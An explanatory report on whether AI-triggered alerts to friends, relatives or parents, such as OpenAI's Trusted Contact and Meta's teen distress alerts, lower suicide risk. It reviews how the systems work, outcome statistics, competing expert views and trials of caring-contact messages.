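# Does Prompting Friends and Family to Reach Out Reduce Suicide Risk?

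## How an AI alert is meant to bring help, and how results are measured

An AI-triggered alert is a message sent to a third party after software, with or without human review, flags a user as possibly at risk of suicide. The recipient, usually a parent, other relative or friend, learns that something worrying came up and is asked to check in. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began alerting parents in September 2025 and added a version for adults in May 2026. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, introduced two kinds of alert for parents in 2026. The companies' announcements explain how the alerts work but include no figures on whether they lower the number of people who attempt or die by suicide.

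Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour. The website Find a Helpline lists services in many other countries.

The question has become pressing because many people now tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts. Over a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users expressed such thoughts in their chats, according to a figure that OpenAI gave the BBC and that Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* repeats. Some people tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided in a chatbot but not in her therapist, parents or best friend.

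Other safeguards address only the user. According to Google's *An update on our mental health work*, Gemini shows a one-touch link to a crisis hotline when a conversation suggests a crisis. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* says that Claude also directs users to a helpline. US state laws have so far taken the same approach. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by the middle of the year, all of which require operators to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis resources. From July 2027, operators in California must also report how many referrals they issue each year, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, but that count doesn't measure whether the referrals make users safer.

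The case for alerting a third party also rests on the idea that social connection protects against suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) cites expert guidance that ranks it among the most important protective factors. Separate evidence is needed to show that messaging a friend or relative lowers the risk of someone already in crisis. People with close ties may differ from isolated people in health, money and much else, and a twenty-year friendship is very different from a text message that prompts one phone call.

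### Trusted Contact

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026 as an optional feature for adults (18 and over, or 19 and over in South Korea). The user names one other adult in the settings. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* asks for that person's name and email address, recommends adding a phone number, and advises the user to discuss with them beforehand what sort of check-in would help. ChatGPT then sends the person an invitation that explains the role. The feature stays off until they accept, which they must do within a week. If they decline or don't respond in time, the user can name somebody else.

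To correct a contact's phone number, the user has to remove the contact and invite them again, and the contact has to accept again. A contact who changes their mind can ask OpenAI's support staff to remove them, though OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says this may take up to a week.

Once the feature is active, automated systems monitor the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern. When they flag one, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, human reviewers see a conversation only after the user has received this warning. The user therefore learns of a possible alert before a person has judged whether to send one, and may well react to the warning itself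 by calling the contact, taking back what they wrote or closing the app.

Next, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour but does not say how often it does. If the reviewers decide that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. The notice includes the general reason for the alert, a request to check in, and a link to advice on how to do so, but no transcript or details of the chat. In its sample notice, OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe and that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI's separate guide, *Being someone's trusted contact*, suggests what to say.

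The launch post and the help page differ on what triggers an alert. The post refers to users who may have discussed harming themselves and to a notice saying that self-harm came up, while the help page refers throughout to suicide. Self-harm also includes injury without any intent to die, so a system that looks for it would send alerts about a wider group of people. The difference may well reflect loose drafting in the post rather than a change of policy. In Engadget's account of the launch, the notice to the contact opened with the words "may be going through a difficult time", and a further screen stated that the user had discussed suicide. Anyone evaluating the feature would first need to establish which behaviour triggers an alert, because a count of alerts is hard to interpret without that information.

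In September 2026, the feature did not yet work in ChatGPT's voice mode, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature had "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact extends a system that OpenAI built earlier for teenagers. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how a parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if one sends an invitation and the other accepts. If the software then detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If the team finds acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted from the start that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and judged this better than staying silent.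 The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified.

Neither the 2025 announcement nor the later help pages mention warning the teenager before the review, as adults are warned. The range of triggers has grown. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed serious self-harm concerns and bans for conversations about acts of violence. By late October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also listed behaviours that may point to disordered eating. An alert to a parent may therefore concern something other than suicide, and a count of all such alerts would mix several problems.

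Meta's first alerts were based on searches, not conversations. *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced in February that Instagram would notify parents who use its supervision tools when a teenager repeatedly tries to search for terms about suicide or self-harm within a short period, with the threshold set at "a few searches". Parents receive an email, text or WhatsApp message and a notification in the app, and can open expert advice on how to raise the subject. Instagram blocks the searches and shows the teenager helplines instead. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and have been available to supervising parents worldwide since 13 August 2026. Meta doesn't mention human reviewers, who would have little to judge in a simple count of searches.

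In July Meta extended the idea to its chatbot. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (Meta, 2026) says that a dedicated AI system flags chats in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and that a person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta links this review to its continuing work on detection, so it is unclear whether the review will last. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026), citing the technology site CNET, reports that the parent receives a notification and expert advice but not the teenager's exact message. The alerts began in the same four countries, and Meta promised them to supervising parents elsewhere by the end of 2026. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's chat suggests an imminent risk of suicide.

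OpenAI and Meta both use human reviewers, but with different thresholds for sending an alert. OpenAI's reviewers send a notice about an adult if they find that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern. Meta's reviewers alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta's more permissive rule should miss fewer teenagers in danger but alarm more parents who have no cause for concern. Meta had warned in February that too many unnecessary notifications could make them less useful overall, presumably because parents who have had false alarms take later alerts less seriously.

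| System | Who consents | Who is told | What the alert shares | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | The adult user opts in; the contact accepts within a week | One adult whom the user chose; the user gets a warning first | General reason, request to check in, link to advice; no chat details | Yes, before every notice |
| ChatGPT parental controls | Parent and teenager both agree to link accounts; alerts are then on by default | The linked parent or guardian | Type of concern and support resources; no chat details | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating; the process may differ for account deactivations |
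| Meta AI chat alerts | Families enrol in Instagram supervision; no separate consent mentioned | Supervising parents | Notice of the concern and expert advice; not the exact message | Yes, for every flagged chat |
| Instagram search alerts | Families enrol in Instagram supervision; Meta told parents and teenagers before the alerts began | Supervising parents | The fact of repeated searches, and expert advice | None mentioned |

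The first two columns affect how well evidence from a trial applies to each group. An adult chooses a confidant to be notified, and the confidant agrees to it. For a teenager, the person notified is whoever supervises the account, who may not be the person the teenager would have chosen. A trial in which patients named their own supporters is therefore better evidence for adults' alerts than for teenagers'.

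### The chain from disclosure to lower risk

All four systems depend on a sequence of events that can start only once the feature is in place. The person in danger must disclose this, in a chat or through searches, and software must detect the disclosure. Where there is a review, the reviewers must confirm it. The notified person must then read the notice and make contact. That contact must help, and the at-risk person's chance of attempting suicide must fall. If any step fails, the later steps do not happen.

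Losses along such a chain multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first six steps succeeds for 80% of the people who completed the step before. About 26% of people in danger would then get through all six steps (0.8⁶). If the help halved the risk for those people and did nothing for the rest, and everyone started with the same risk, the number of attempts in the whole group would fall by about 13%. An intervention can therefore greatly help the people it reaches and still be hard to detect in results for the whole group.

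The early steps are the easiest to measure, but they are the furthest from the outcome that matters. OpenAI can count and time its flags, reviews and notices because they happen in its own systems. It can learn whether the friend called, what the friend said and how the following weeks went only by asking or from health records.

The target of under an hour applies only to the review, and an email sent afterward may go unread overnight. OpenAI cautions that a contact may not be able to respond right away and that nobody should rely on the feature alone for safety. A check-in the next morning may still help, but it cannot help the person during the hours before it.

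Disclosure may be the step most likely to fail, though it looks the simplest. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, told NPR about focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. They wanted an alert they could set up in advance, while thinking clearly, but they had already opened up to others. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said in the same report that people who are seriously thinking about suicide tend to believe they are a burden, and she expected those who had never told anyone to be more reluctant to sign up. If she is right, the people with the fewest confidants, for whom an alert might add the most, are also the least likely to have set one up.

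The feature can also have an effect without sending a notice. The warning alone may prompt a user to call the friend, in which case the feature has worked even if reviewers later dismiss the flag. The warning may also teach the user to say less next time, which would keep the system from detecting later crises. A study that looked only at people about whom an alert was sent would miss this effect. A fair test has to compare everyone who had access to the feature with similar people who did not.

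A study can be informative without covering every step from alert to outcome, but its results are evidence only for the steps it tests. A trial of messages from a clinic can show whether receiving contact helps, but not whether a worried brother would call. A trial of training for teachers or classmates comes closer to testing whether someone would reach out, but it starts with a person who noticed the trouble firsthand rather than through an AI alert.

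### Ideation, attempts and deaths

Researchers use three main measures of the final outcome. They usually measure suicidal ideation with a questionnaire about how often, how strongly or how specifically a person has thought of ending their life. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal, self-directed act that could cause injury, done with some intent to die. Researchers count deaths by suicide from death registers, which depend on a coroner or other official to determine intent.

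Ideation is the easiest of these outcomes to study, because it is common and scores can change within weeks. It is also the furthest from what people care about most. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and a treatment can ease such thoughts without changing what people do in a crisis. Alerts can also make the scores less reliable. A student who confided in a chatbot and then got an alarmed call from their mother may answer the next questionnaire more guardedly, which would lower the score even if the suicidal thoughts had not eased.

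Suicide attempts are a more direct measure of risk, but the count depends on the data source. Hospital records leave out anyone who never sought treatment, and interviews rely on memory and candour. An alert could look harmful in hospital data if it prompts a notified person to take someone to hospital after an attempt that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Some studies also count all self-harm, with or without intent to die, so their results do not apply directly to suicide attempts.

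Death is the least ambiguous outcome but the hardest to study, because suicide is rare even in high-risk groups. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 participants would die by suicide within a year under usual care, the treatment a control group receives anyway. That rate is very high, tens of times that of the general population. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the control group would have five deaths on average, and the other group would have three or four if the treatment prevented a quarter of them. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting such an effect at the conventional level of statistical significance, the trial would need roughly 44,000 people in each group. If the outcome were suicide attempts instead, and 100 in every 1,000 participants would make one under usual care, about 2,000 people in each group would be enough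 to detect the same proportional reduction.

Trials also tend to follow people only for months, and they often exclude those in immediate danger, who need care too urgently to wait to be assigned to a group. Both practices make deaths among participants even rarer. Trials that report no difference in deaths are therefore very often too small to detect one.

### Reading a ratio

Most trials report their effect on attempts or deaths as a ratio. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a new form of outreach and 1,000 receive usual care, and that within a year 80 people in the first group and 100 in the second attempt suicide. (The numbers are invented.) The risk ratio divides one risk by the other:

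(80 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,000) = 0.80

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference in risk between the groups, and a ratio below 1 would mean a lower risk in the treated group. Here, the treated group's risk was one fifth lower.

The odds ratio compares odds, which are the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number who did not:

(80 ÷ 920) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.78

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when an outcome is uncommon, as it is here. They differ more when the outcome is common, as suicidal ideation often is among patients in treatment. If 500 of 1,000 treated people still had suicidal thoughts at the end of a study, against 600 of 1,000 in the control group, the risk ratio would be 0.83 and the odds ratio 0.67. A reader who mistook the odds ratio for the risk ratio would think the treatment had reduced the risk by 33%, twice the actual 17%.

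A hazard ratio takes time into account by comparing the rates at which people in the two groups have the event at any given moment, among those who have not yet had it. In the example above, it would be about 0.79 if both rates held steady through the year. The method includes people the researchers lose track of, since someone who leaves after four months still contributes four months of information. Its weakness is that a single hazard ratio averages over the whole period, so if a check-in protected somebody for only a week, the ratio for the full year would show almost no effect.

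Each of these figures should be read with its confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. For the risk ratio of 0.80, the interval runs from 0.60 to 1.06, so the outreach may have cut attempts by as much as 40% or raised them by as much as 6%. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the trial does not establish whether the outreach had an effect. Had the trial been ten times as large, with 800 attempts against 1,000, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the interval would shrink to between 0.73 and 0.87.

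The ratio also doesn't show how many people could benefit. In this example, the treated group had 20 fewer attempts per 1,000 people, or one fewer for every 50 who received the outreach. If only 1 person in 1,000 would otherwise attempt suicide that year, the same ratio of 0.80 would mean one fewer attempt for every 5,000 who received it.

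## Three views on whether to prompt friends and family

Hardly anyone disputes that supportive friends and relatives matter to a person in crisis, but people disagree about whether a company should prompt them to reach out. Some want alerts now, because social connection protects against suicide. Others find the idea plausible but want evidence before anyone claims a benefit. A third group expects alerts to expose some users to unsafe relatives and to lead others to keep quiet about their distress. Several clinicians hold parts of more than one position.

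### Connection protects, so prompt now

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact with two endorsements. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association (APA), described social connection as "a powerful protective factor", especially in times of distress, and said that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out when it matters. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, called the feature a step forward for people at vulnerable moments. The APA helped OpenAI develop the feature, and De Choudhury sits on the company's advisory council on well-being, so neither is a disinterested judge. They also did not say that notifying a friend lowers the number of suicide attempts.

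Charities have made similar arguments. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, welcomed Instagram's alerts because timely information can help parents support a struggling child. The Jed Foundation, which works to prevent suicide among young people, urges companies in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* to build pathways to human connection and not to replace it. The foundation wants software to encourage distressed young people to turn to others. That supports ChatGPT's nudge to the user, which comes before any review, more directly than it supports messaging someone else.

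The best argument for the message itself is that it asks someone other than the person in crisis to act. A helpline link leaves the next step to that person, who may be the least able to take it. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who runs Now Matters Now, struggled with suicidal thoughts as a young adult. She told NPR that being with other people, building a relationship and saying aloud how she really feels all make her less likely to end her life. If she is right, a friend with no clinical skill may do some good just by turning up.

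OpenAI's policy for teenagers goes further than asking someone to check in. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* states that OpenAI will try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who has suicidal thoughts and, if it can't reach them and harm is imminent, will contact the authorities. In the same post, the company concedes that its principles of safety, freedom and privacy conflict.

### Joiner's interpersonal theory

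A well-known theory of suicide explains how a friend's call might help. The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the interpersonal theory in 2005, and Van Orden and colleagues set it out more fully in 2010, according to *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour*. Joiner traces the desire to die to two states of mind:

- **Thwarted belongingness** is an unmet need to belong, which a person feels as loneliness or exclusion.
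- **Perceived burdensomeness** is the belief that one is a burden and that others would be better off without one. The belief can be sincere and completely wrong.

These states lead to passive thoughts of death. The thoughts become an active wish to die when the person also loses hope that either state will change, as *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* (2024) explains. Joiner adds a condition, **acquired capability**, to explain why most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt. It consists of a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain. People acquire it through repeated painful or frightening experiences, such as physical abuse, combat or earlier suicidal behaviour. It may also have a genetic component, according to *How Is the Presence of Company Related to Thwarted Belongingness*.

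A friend's call could do little about capability, which may have built up over years. But the theory holds that an attempt requires both desire and capability, so weakening the desire would be enough. A call that leaves someone feeling wanted should ease thwarted belongingness. Its effect on burdensomeness is harder to predict. A friend who is glad to talk gives the person a reason to doubt that they are a burden, but one who calls in a panic, having left work because of a text from a technology company, may seem to confirm that they are. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect benefit from a good conversation and harm from a bad one, but a company can't use it to predict which its notice will produce.

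Researchers have tested parts of the theory more than the whole. In 2021, Joiner and colleagues themselves called for a test of the complete model, and the 2024 review found that nobody had run one in adolescents.

### What the observational evidence can support

Evans's claim that connection protects people rests largely on observational studies of social support and suicidal thoughts. *The Association Between Social Support and Suicidal Ideation Among Undergraduate Students* (Chen, Khan and Mohd Rameli, 2026) pooled 15 such studies with more than 26,000 students. The correlation between support and suicidal ideation was −0.33, with a confidence interval from −0.40 to −0.25. (A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.) Differences in support were therefore associated with about 11% of the variation in ideation scores (the correlation squared). Family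 support had the most consistent link with suicidal ideation.

The results behind this average differed between studies far more than chance would explain, and larger studies tended to find weaker links. More importantly, all 15 studies measured support and ideation at the same time, so they cannot show which came first.

Studies that follow people over time give stronger evidence on this point. Song, Wang and colleagues reviewed 22 such studies, all of Chinese university students, in *Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (2026). The odds of later suicidal ideation were about a third lower among students with more support (odds ratio 0.66, confidence interval 0.48 to 0.91). No protective factor had a statistically significant link to later attempts, the outcome that matters more here.

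For suicide attempts, the most useful figures are on loneliness, which is related to low support but not the same thing. *Loneliness as an Interface Between Alzheimer's Disease and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 43 studies and found that lonely people had 2.54 times the odds of a suicide attempt (2.13 to 3.04). In the three studies that followed people over time, where loneliness came before the attempt, the ratio was much lower, at 1.47 (1.00 to 2.16).

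The link may be weaker still among people who are already ill, who are more like the people an alert would be about. *Longitudinal associations between loneliness and outcomes of Common Mental Disorders (CMDs)* covers six studies of loneliness and later suicidal ideation. Two found that lonelier people fared worse, while three found no significant link. One of the three followed people with both a common mental disorder and suicidal thoughts for up to nine years, and loneliness barely predicted whether the thoughts persisted (odds ratio 1.03, 0.88 to 1.20).

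Even a strong and consistent association would not show that a prompted contact works. Depression can make people withdraw from friends, and can make the friends they still have seem distant. It also causes suicidal thoughts. An invented example shows how far this alone could go. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students are depressed, and that support has no effect whatever on suicidal thoughts:

| | Report little support | Of these, have suicidal thoughts | Report good support | Of these, have suicidal thoughts |
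|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 depressed students | 120 | 36 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| 800 other students | 160 | 8 (5%) | 640 | 32 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 280 | 44 (16%) | 720 | 56 (8%) |

The odds of suicidal thoughts are about 2.2 times as high among students with little support, yet giving every student more support might not prevent any cases. Researchers can adjust for depression if they have measured it well, but they can't adjust for every other difference between people with and without close ties.

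Most surveys in the review by Chen and colleagues measured whether people believed help was available, whereas an alert tries to get someone to give it. Findings about believing help is available may not apply to receiving it. *Impact of COVID-19 on psychological distress in subsequent stages of the pandemic* found that people who received more help were more distressed, while those who rated the help as better were less distressed. The first result is probably because distress attracts help. The study was not about suicide, but it gives reason not to assume that more contact is always better. Its results on quality suggest that what the friend says could matter as much as whether the friend calls.

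### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, has added much to the case for alerts. She had been using ChatGPT as a therapist named Harry. In early November 2024 she told it that she planned to end her life. She also wrote that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not intend to. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone and, at various points, suggested professional help, a list of emergency contacts and the 988 lifeline. NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the lifeline.

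Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, asked in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025) whether the chatbot should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. Reiley compares the chatbot to human therapists, whose duty of confidentiality has limits when a client's life is at risk. Her argument is serious because the chatbot had information that the parents lacked, and they were willing and able to help.

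However, she told her parents on 14 December that she was suicidal, as Reiley recounts in an interview with Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*. They went to her at once. She assured them that the crisis had passed, and they kept looking for medical explanations for her symptoms. She died about seven weeks later. NPR's account of a woman who told no one except ChatGPT is therefore accurate for the autumn, but by winter her parents knew of the danger, though not the depth of her distress.

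An alert in early November could have given her parents five or six weeks' more warning. One in January might have made them doubt her reassurances, though they would have learned little new from today's notices, which leave out the details of the chat. She would also have had to sign up for the alerts. In RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Reiley says the most important instruction in the ready-made prompt that turned ChatGPT into Harry was not to betray the user's confidence. Someone who wants that from a chatbot may not name a contact for it to notify.

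The case shows that a chatbot can receive a disclosure weeks before the family does, but not that passing the disclosure on would have saved her. Reiley herself writes that nobody can know whether even a therapist's intervention, such as inpatient treatment, would have done so.

### Plausible but unproven

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that Trusted Contact is a small step in the right direction. The feature leaves users responsible for setting it up, and they can switch to an account with no contact attached. Wilcox would prefer AI companies to work with crisis services such as 988, so that a trained person could join the conversation and offer help immediately.

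Under her proposal, it is not enough for a company to show that an alert is better than nothing if the realistic alternative is a trained counsellor who can respond within minutes. But a friend can sometimes sit with someone all evening or drive them to an appointment, which a counsellor cannot do. Nobody has compared the two in chatbot users, and a company could well offer both.

Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, told NPR that a chatbot cannot help a patient work out whom to name as a contact the way a trained clinician can. A clinician might ask how a brother reacted last time, or whether a partner is part of the trouble, while ChatGPT asks for a name and an email address. Lockman still regards the feature as another opportunity for human support, so her doubts are about how well it will work and for whom.

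Neither Wilcox nor Lockman had outcome data. In *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026), the reporter replied "We don't know yet" when a radio host asked whether Trusted Contact was helping people at risk.

Trials of caring messages, coached supporters and training cannot settle the question either, because an AI-triggered alert has a different sender, message and recipient. A company writes to a relative, who must then improvise what to say to the person in danger. A good result for a kind letter from a hospital is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a phone call from a frightened relative.

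A researcher who had tested how chatbots respond to 30 questions about suicide made the clearest demand for better evidence. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), the researcher criticised a study of a mental health product for having no control group. Emotional distress improved very modestly after one month and not at all after three, yet the company could now tell schools that published research showed significant benefits. The researcher wanted an independent body to set benchmarks and require companies to show how they perform on them.

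The lack of a control group would be an especially serious flaw in a study of alerts. An alert goes out when someone appears to be at their worst, and many people in that state feel better a few weeks later whatever anyone does. A company that surveyed users before and after an alert would probably find an improvement even if nobody had read the alerts.

OpenAI could test whether its invitations help without denying anyone the feature. It could choose at random which users to invite, leave the feature open to everyone else, and compare suicide attempts in the two groups. Supporters of immediate alerts can reply that people are in danger now and that a trial takes time. That reply would be stronger if every user already had the feature, but NPR's reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a message about it, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told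 about it either.

### Alerts can do net harm

Alerts to parents have drawn the sharpest criticism. When Meta announced its search alerts, Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity founded in memory of a London teenager, warned that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good", according to the BBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*. *London charity criticises Instagram's new parent alerts* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that he accepted that every parent would want to know, but still thought the notifications flimsy.

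The word "forced" fits these alerts better than it fits Trusted Contact, because a teenager doesn't choose who is told. The danger is greatest when the teenager's distress comes from home, or when the teenager has told the chatbot something else the parents would punish, such as being gay or transgender. Even an alert without the transcript can lead a parent to demand the phone and read the conversation.

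The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, has raised a related concern about the CHATBOT Act, a bill before Congress that would make AI companies offer parents a family account with a full record of a teenager's conversations. EFF warns that other people could gain access to the record through a hacked account or a family dispute. It objects to compulsory, wholesale monitoring, not to suicide alerts or to parents freely choosing a service with such accounts. A brief suicide alert reveals far less than a full record, but what it reveals is among the most sensitive facts about a person.

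False alarms add to the risk. In Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says it knows of no highly accurate, scalable way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Hanson asks whether systems that flag ordinary frustration or hypothetical remarks will lead to needless intrusions on privacy.

A small risk of harm, spread over many people who were in less danger than the software judged, can cancel a real benefit to a few. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company sends alerts about 1,000 people, that 50 of them would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and that the check-ins prevent 10 of those attempts. If badly handled confrontations led 10 of the other 950 people, or 1 in 95, to attempt suicide, the alerts would not reduce the total number of attempts. This example isn't evidence that alerts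 cause such harm.

Alerts may also do harm even if none are sent, by discouraging people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Reiley, who wants AI companies to do more, told Hepburn that many people confide in chatbots because their families won't find out and nobody will commit them to hospital against their will. She did not claim to know how to resolve this problem. Setting up alerts also carries some risk. Wilcox pointed out that a user whose chosen contact doesn't accept the invitation may feel worse for having asked, which is a particular worry for someone who already believes they are a burden.

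How much harm such silence would do depends on how much confiding in a chatbot helps. If the conversation calms people or leads them to a helpline, deterring it takes away something useful. Reiley believes the chatbot instead gave her daughter an outlet that let her keep her secret from everyone else. If so, some people who stopped confiding in software might talk to a friend, while others would tell nobody. Neither Burrows nor EFF has offered figures on how many people would do each. The companies could check whether disclosures fall after they introduce alerts, but they have published no figures either.

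### Where the views part

All three groups could accept that a good conversation with a trusted person helps. They disagree about which steps between a disclosure and a lower risk of suicide are likely to fail, and therefore about what evidence should persuade them. The findings in the last column are inferred from each group's arguments and are not conditions its members have stated.

| Position | Links in the chain that its holders doubt | Finding that should change their minds |
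|---|---|---|
| Prompt now (Evans, De Choudhury, OpenAI) | That people in crisis will reach out without a prompt | A large randomised trial in which people offered alerts attempt suicide as often as others, or more often |
| Plausible but unproven (Wilcox, Lockman) | That those at highest risk will sign up, and that contact from an untrained friend will lower their risk | Fewer attempts among everyone offered the feature than in a control group |
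| Risk of net harm (Burrows; EFF on the monitoring of teenagers) | That the notified person is safe and will respond well, and that users will go on disclosing | Fewer attempts, with no rise in coercion or family conflict and no fall in disclosure, including among teenagers with unsafe homes |

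## Do caring messages from clinicians and crisis services reduce suicidal behaviour?

Caring contacts are short messages of concern that a clinician or health service sends to a person at risk of suicide, usually several times over a year or more. They can be letters, postcards, emails or texts. The sender wishes the person well and often gives a number to call, but does not ask for a reply. Researchers use the term "brief contact interventions" for caring contacts, follow-up calls and crisis cards, which tell the holder how to get help quickly.

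Trials of these messages test whether hearing from someone who cares makes a person less likely to attempt suicide, which is only one of the steps an AI-triggered alert depends on.

### Motto's letters

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto believed supportive, long-term contact that made no demands could ease a suicidal person's isolation, according to The Hospitalist's *What Effect Can a ‘Caring Message’ Intervention Have?* (2025). He was most interested in people who turn down treatment, since a clinic has few other ways to reach them. His team approached about 3,000 people in San Francisco one month after they left hospital, where they had been treated for depression or a suicidal crisis. Of these, 843 had refused further care. Motto and his colleague Alan Bostrom randomly assigned 389 to receive letters and the other 454 to receive no further contact.

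Each letter came from the member of the research team who had interviewed the patient in hospital. In a few sentences, the writer expressed hope that things were going well and said the staff would be glad to hear back. The team wrote every month for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for four more years, for a total of 24 letters.

Motto and Bostrom report in *Post-Crisis Suicide Prevention Without Therapy* that the group that received letters had a lower suicide rate in all five years of contact. After the letters stopped, the rates in the two groups converged. In their full paper, published in 2001, the difference was statistically significant for the first two years (p = 0.04). If the letters had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 4 of every 100 such trials. The difference then narrowed and had disappeared by the fourteenth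 year.

The timing fits the idea that the letters themselves helped. Eight of the 24 arrived in the first year, and patients are in the greatest danger in the period after discharge. Motto and Bostrom also counted deaths, which do not depend on what participants tell an interviewer. Their participants had refused care, so they resemble the isolated users who might benefit most from an alert more closely than the patients in most later trials do.

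Still, the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The reduction in suicides was only just statistically significant, and only for the first two of five years. That does not justify the confidence of *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a review of clinical approaches to suicide, which says the letters reduced suicides and calls the study transformative. The trial also took place decades ago in one city, among people who would otherwise have had no follow-up. Many discharged patients today already get some, so a letter may add little for them.

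### Six later trials

Later researchers changed the medium, the schedule and the patients. Teams led by Gregory Carter in Australia, Annette Beautrais in New Zealand and Hossein Hassanian-Moghaddam in Iran (the Postcards in Persia trial) sent postcards. Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues tested a World Health Organization (WHO) programme in five countries. Katherine Anne Comtois's team sent text messages to American soldiers and marines. In France, Guillaume Vaiva's team tested AlgoS, a set of rules for deciding which patient gets a card, a call or a postcard. All six trials compared the contact plus usual care with usual care alone.

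| Trial | Participants | Contact | Result (contact group v. control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 2005 | 772 people treated in hospital for self-harm | 8 postcards over 12 months | 15.1% v. 17.3% harmed themselves again; 101 v. 192 repeat episodes in all |
| Fleischmann, 2008 | 1,867 people seen in emergency departments after an attempt | A one-hour session, then 9 calls or visits over 18 months | 0.2% v. 2.2% died by suicide; 7.6% v. 7.5% made another attempt |
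| Beautrais, 2010 | 327 people seen by a psychiatric emergency service | 6 postcards over 12 months | No significant difference in returns to hospital for self-harm |
| Postcards in Persia, 2011 | 2,300 people treated in hospital for self-harm | Postcards over 12 months | 3.0% v. 5.1% attempted suicide |
| AlgoS, 2018 | 987 people after an attempt | Crisis card, call or postcards, depending on the patient | About 13% v. 17% made another attempt within six months; chance could explain the gap |
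| Comtois, 2019 | 658 soldiers and marines at risk of suicide | 11 texts over 12 months | 9.0% v. 14.9% attempted suicide |

In Carter's study, postcards seem to have made little difference to whether people harmed themselves again, but a much larger difference to how often. In the postcard group, 57 people had 101 repeat episodes, or 1.8 each, while in the control group 68 people had 192, or 2.8 each. A few people with many episodes can change the total a lot, so the difference in episodes is less reliable than it looks. But it was still there after five years, although the postcards had stopped after one, whereas the benefit of Motto's letters faded.

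After adjusting for participants' earlier self-harm, Beautrais's team found no significant difference in how many people returned or how often. People who have harmed themselves several times are much more likely to do so again. In a trial of only 327 people, chance can put more people with that history in one group, and an unadjusted comparison may then make that imbalance look like an effect of the postcards.

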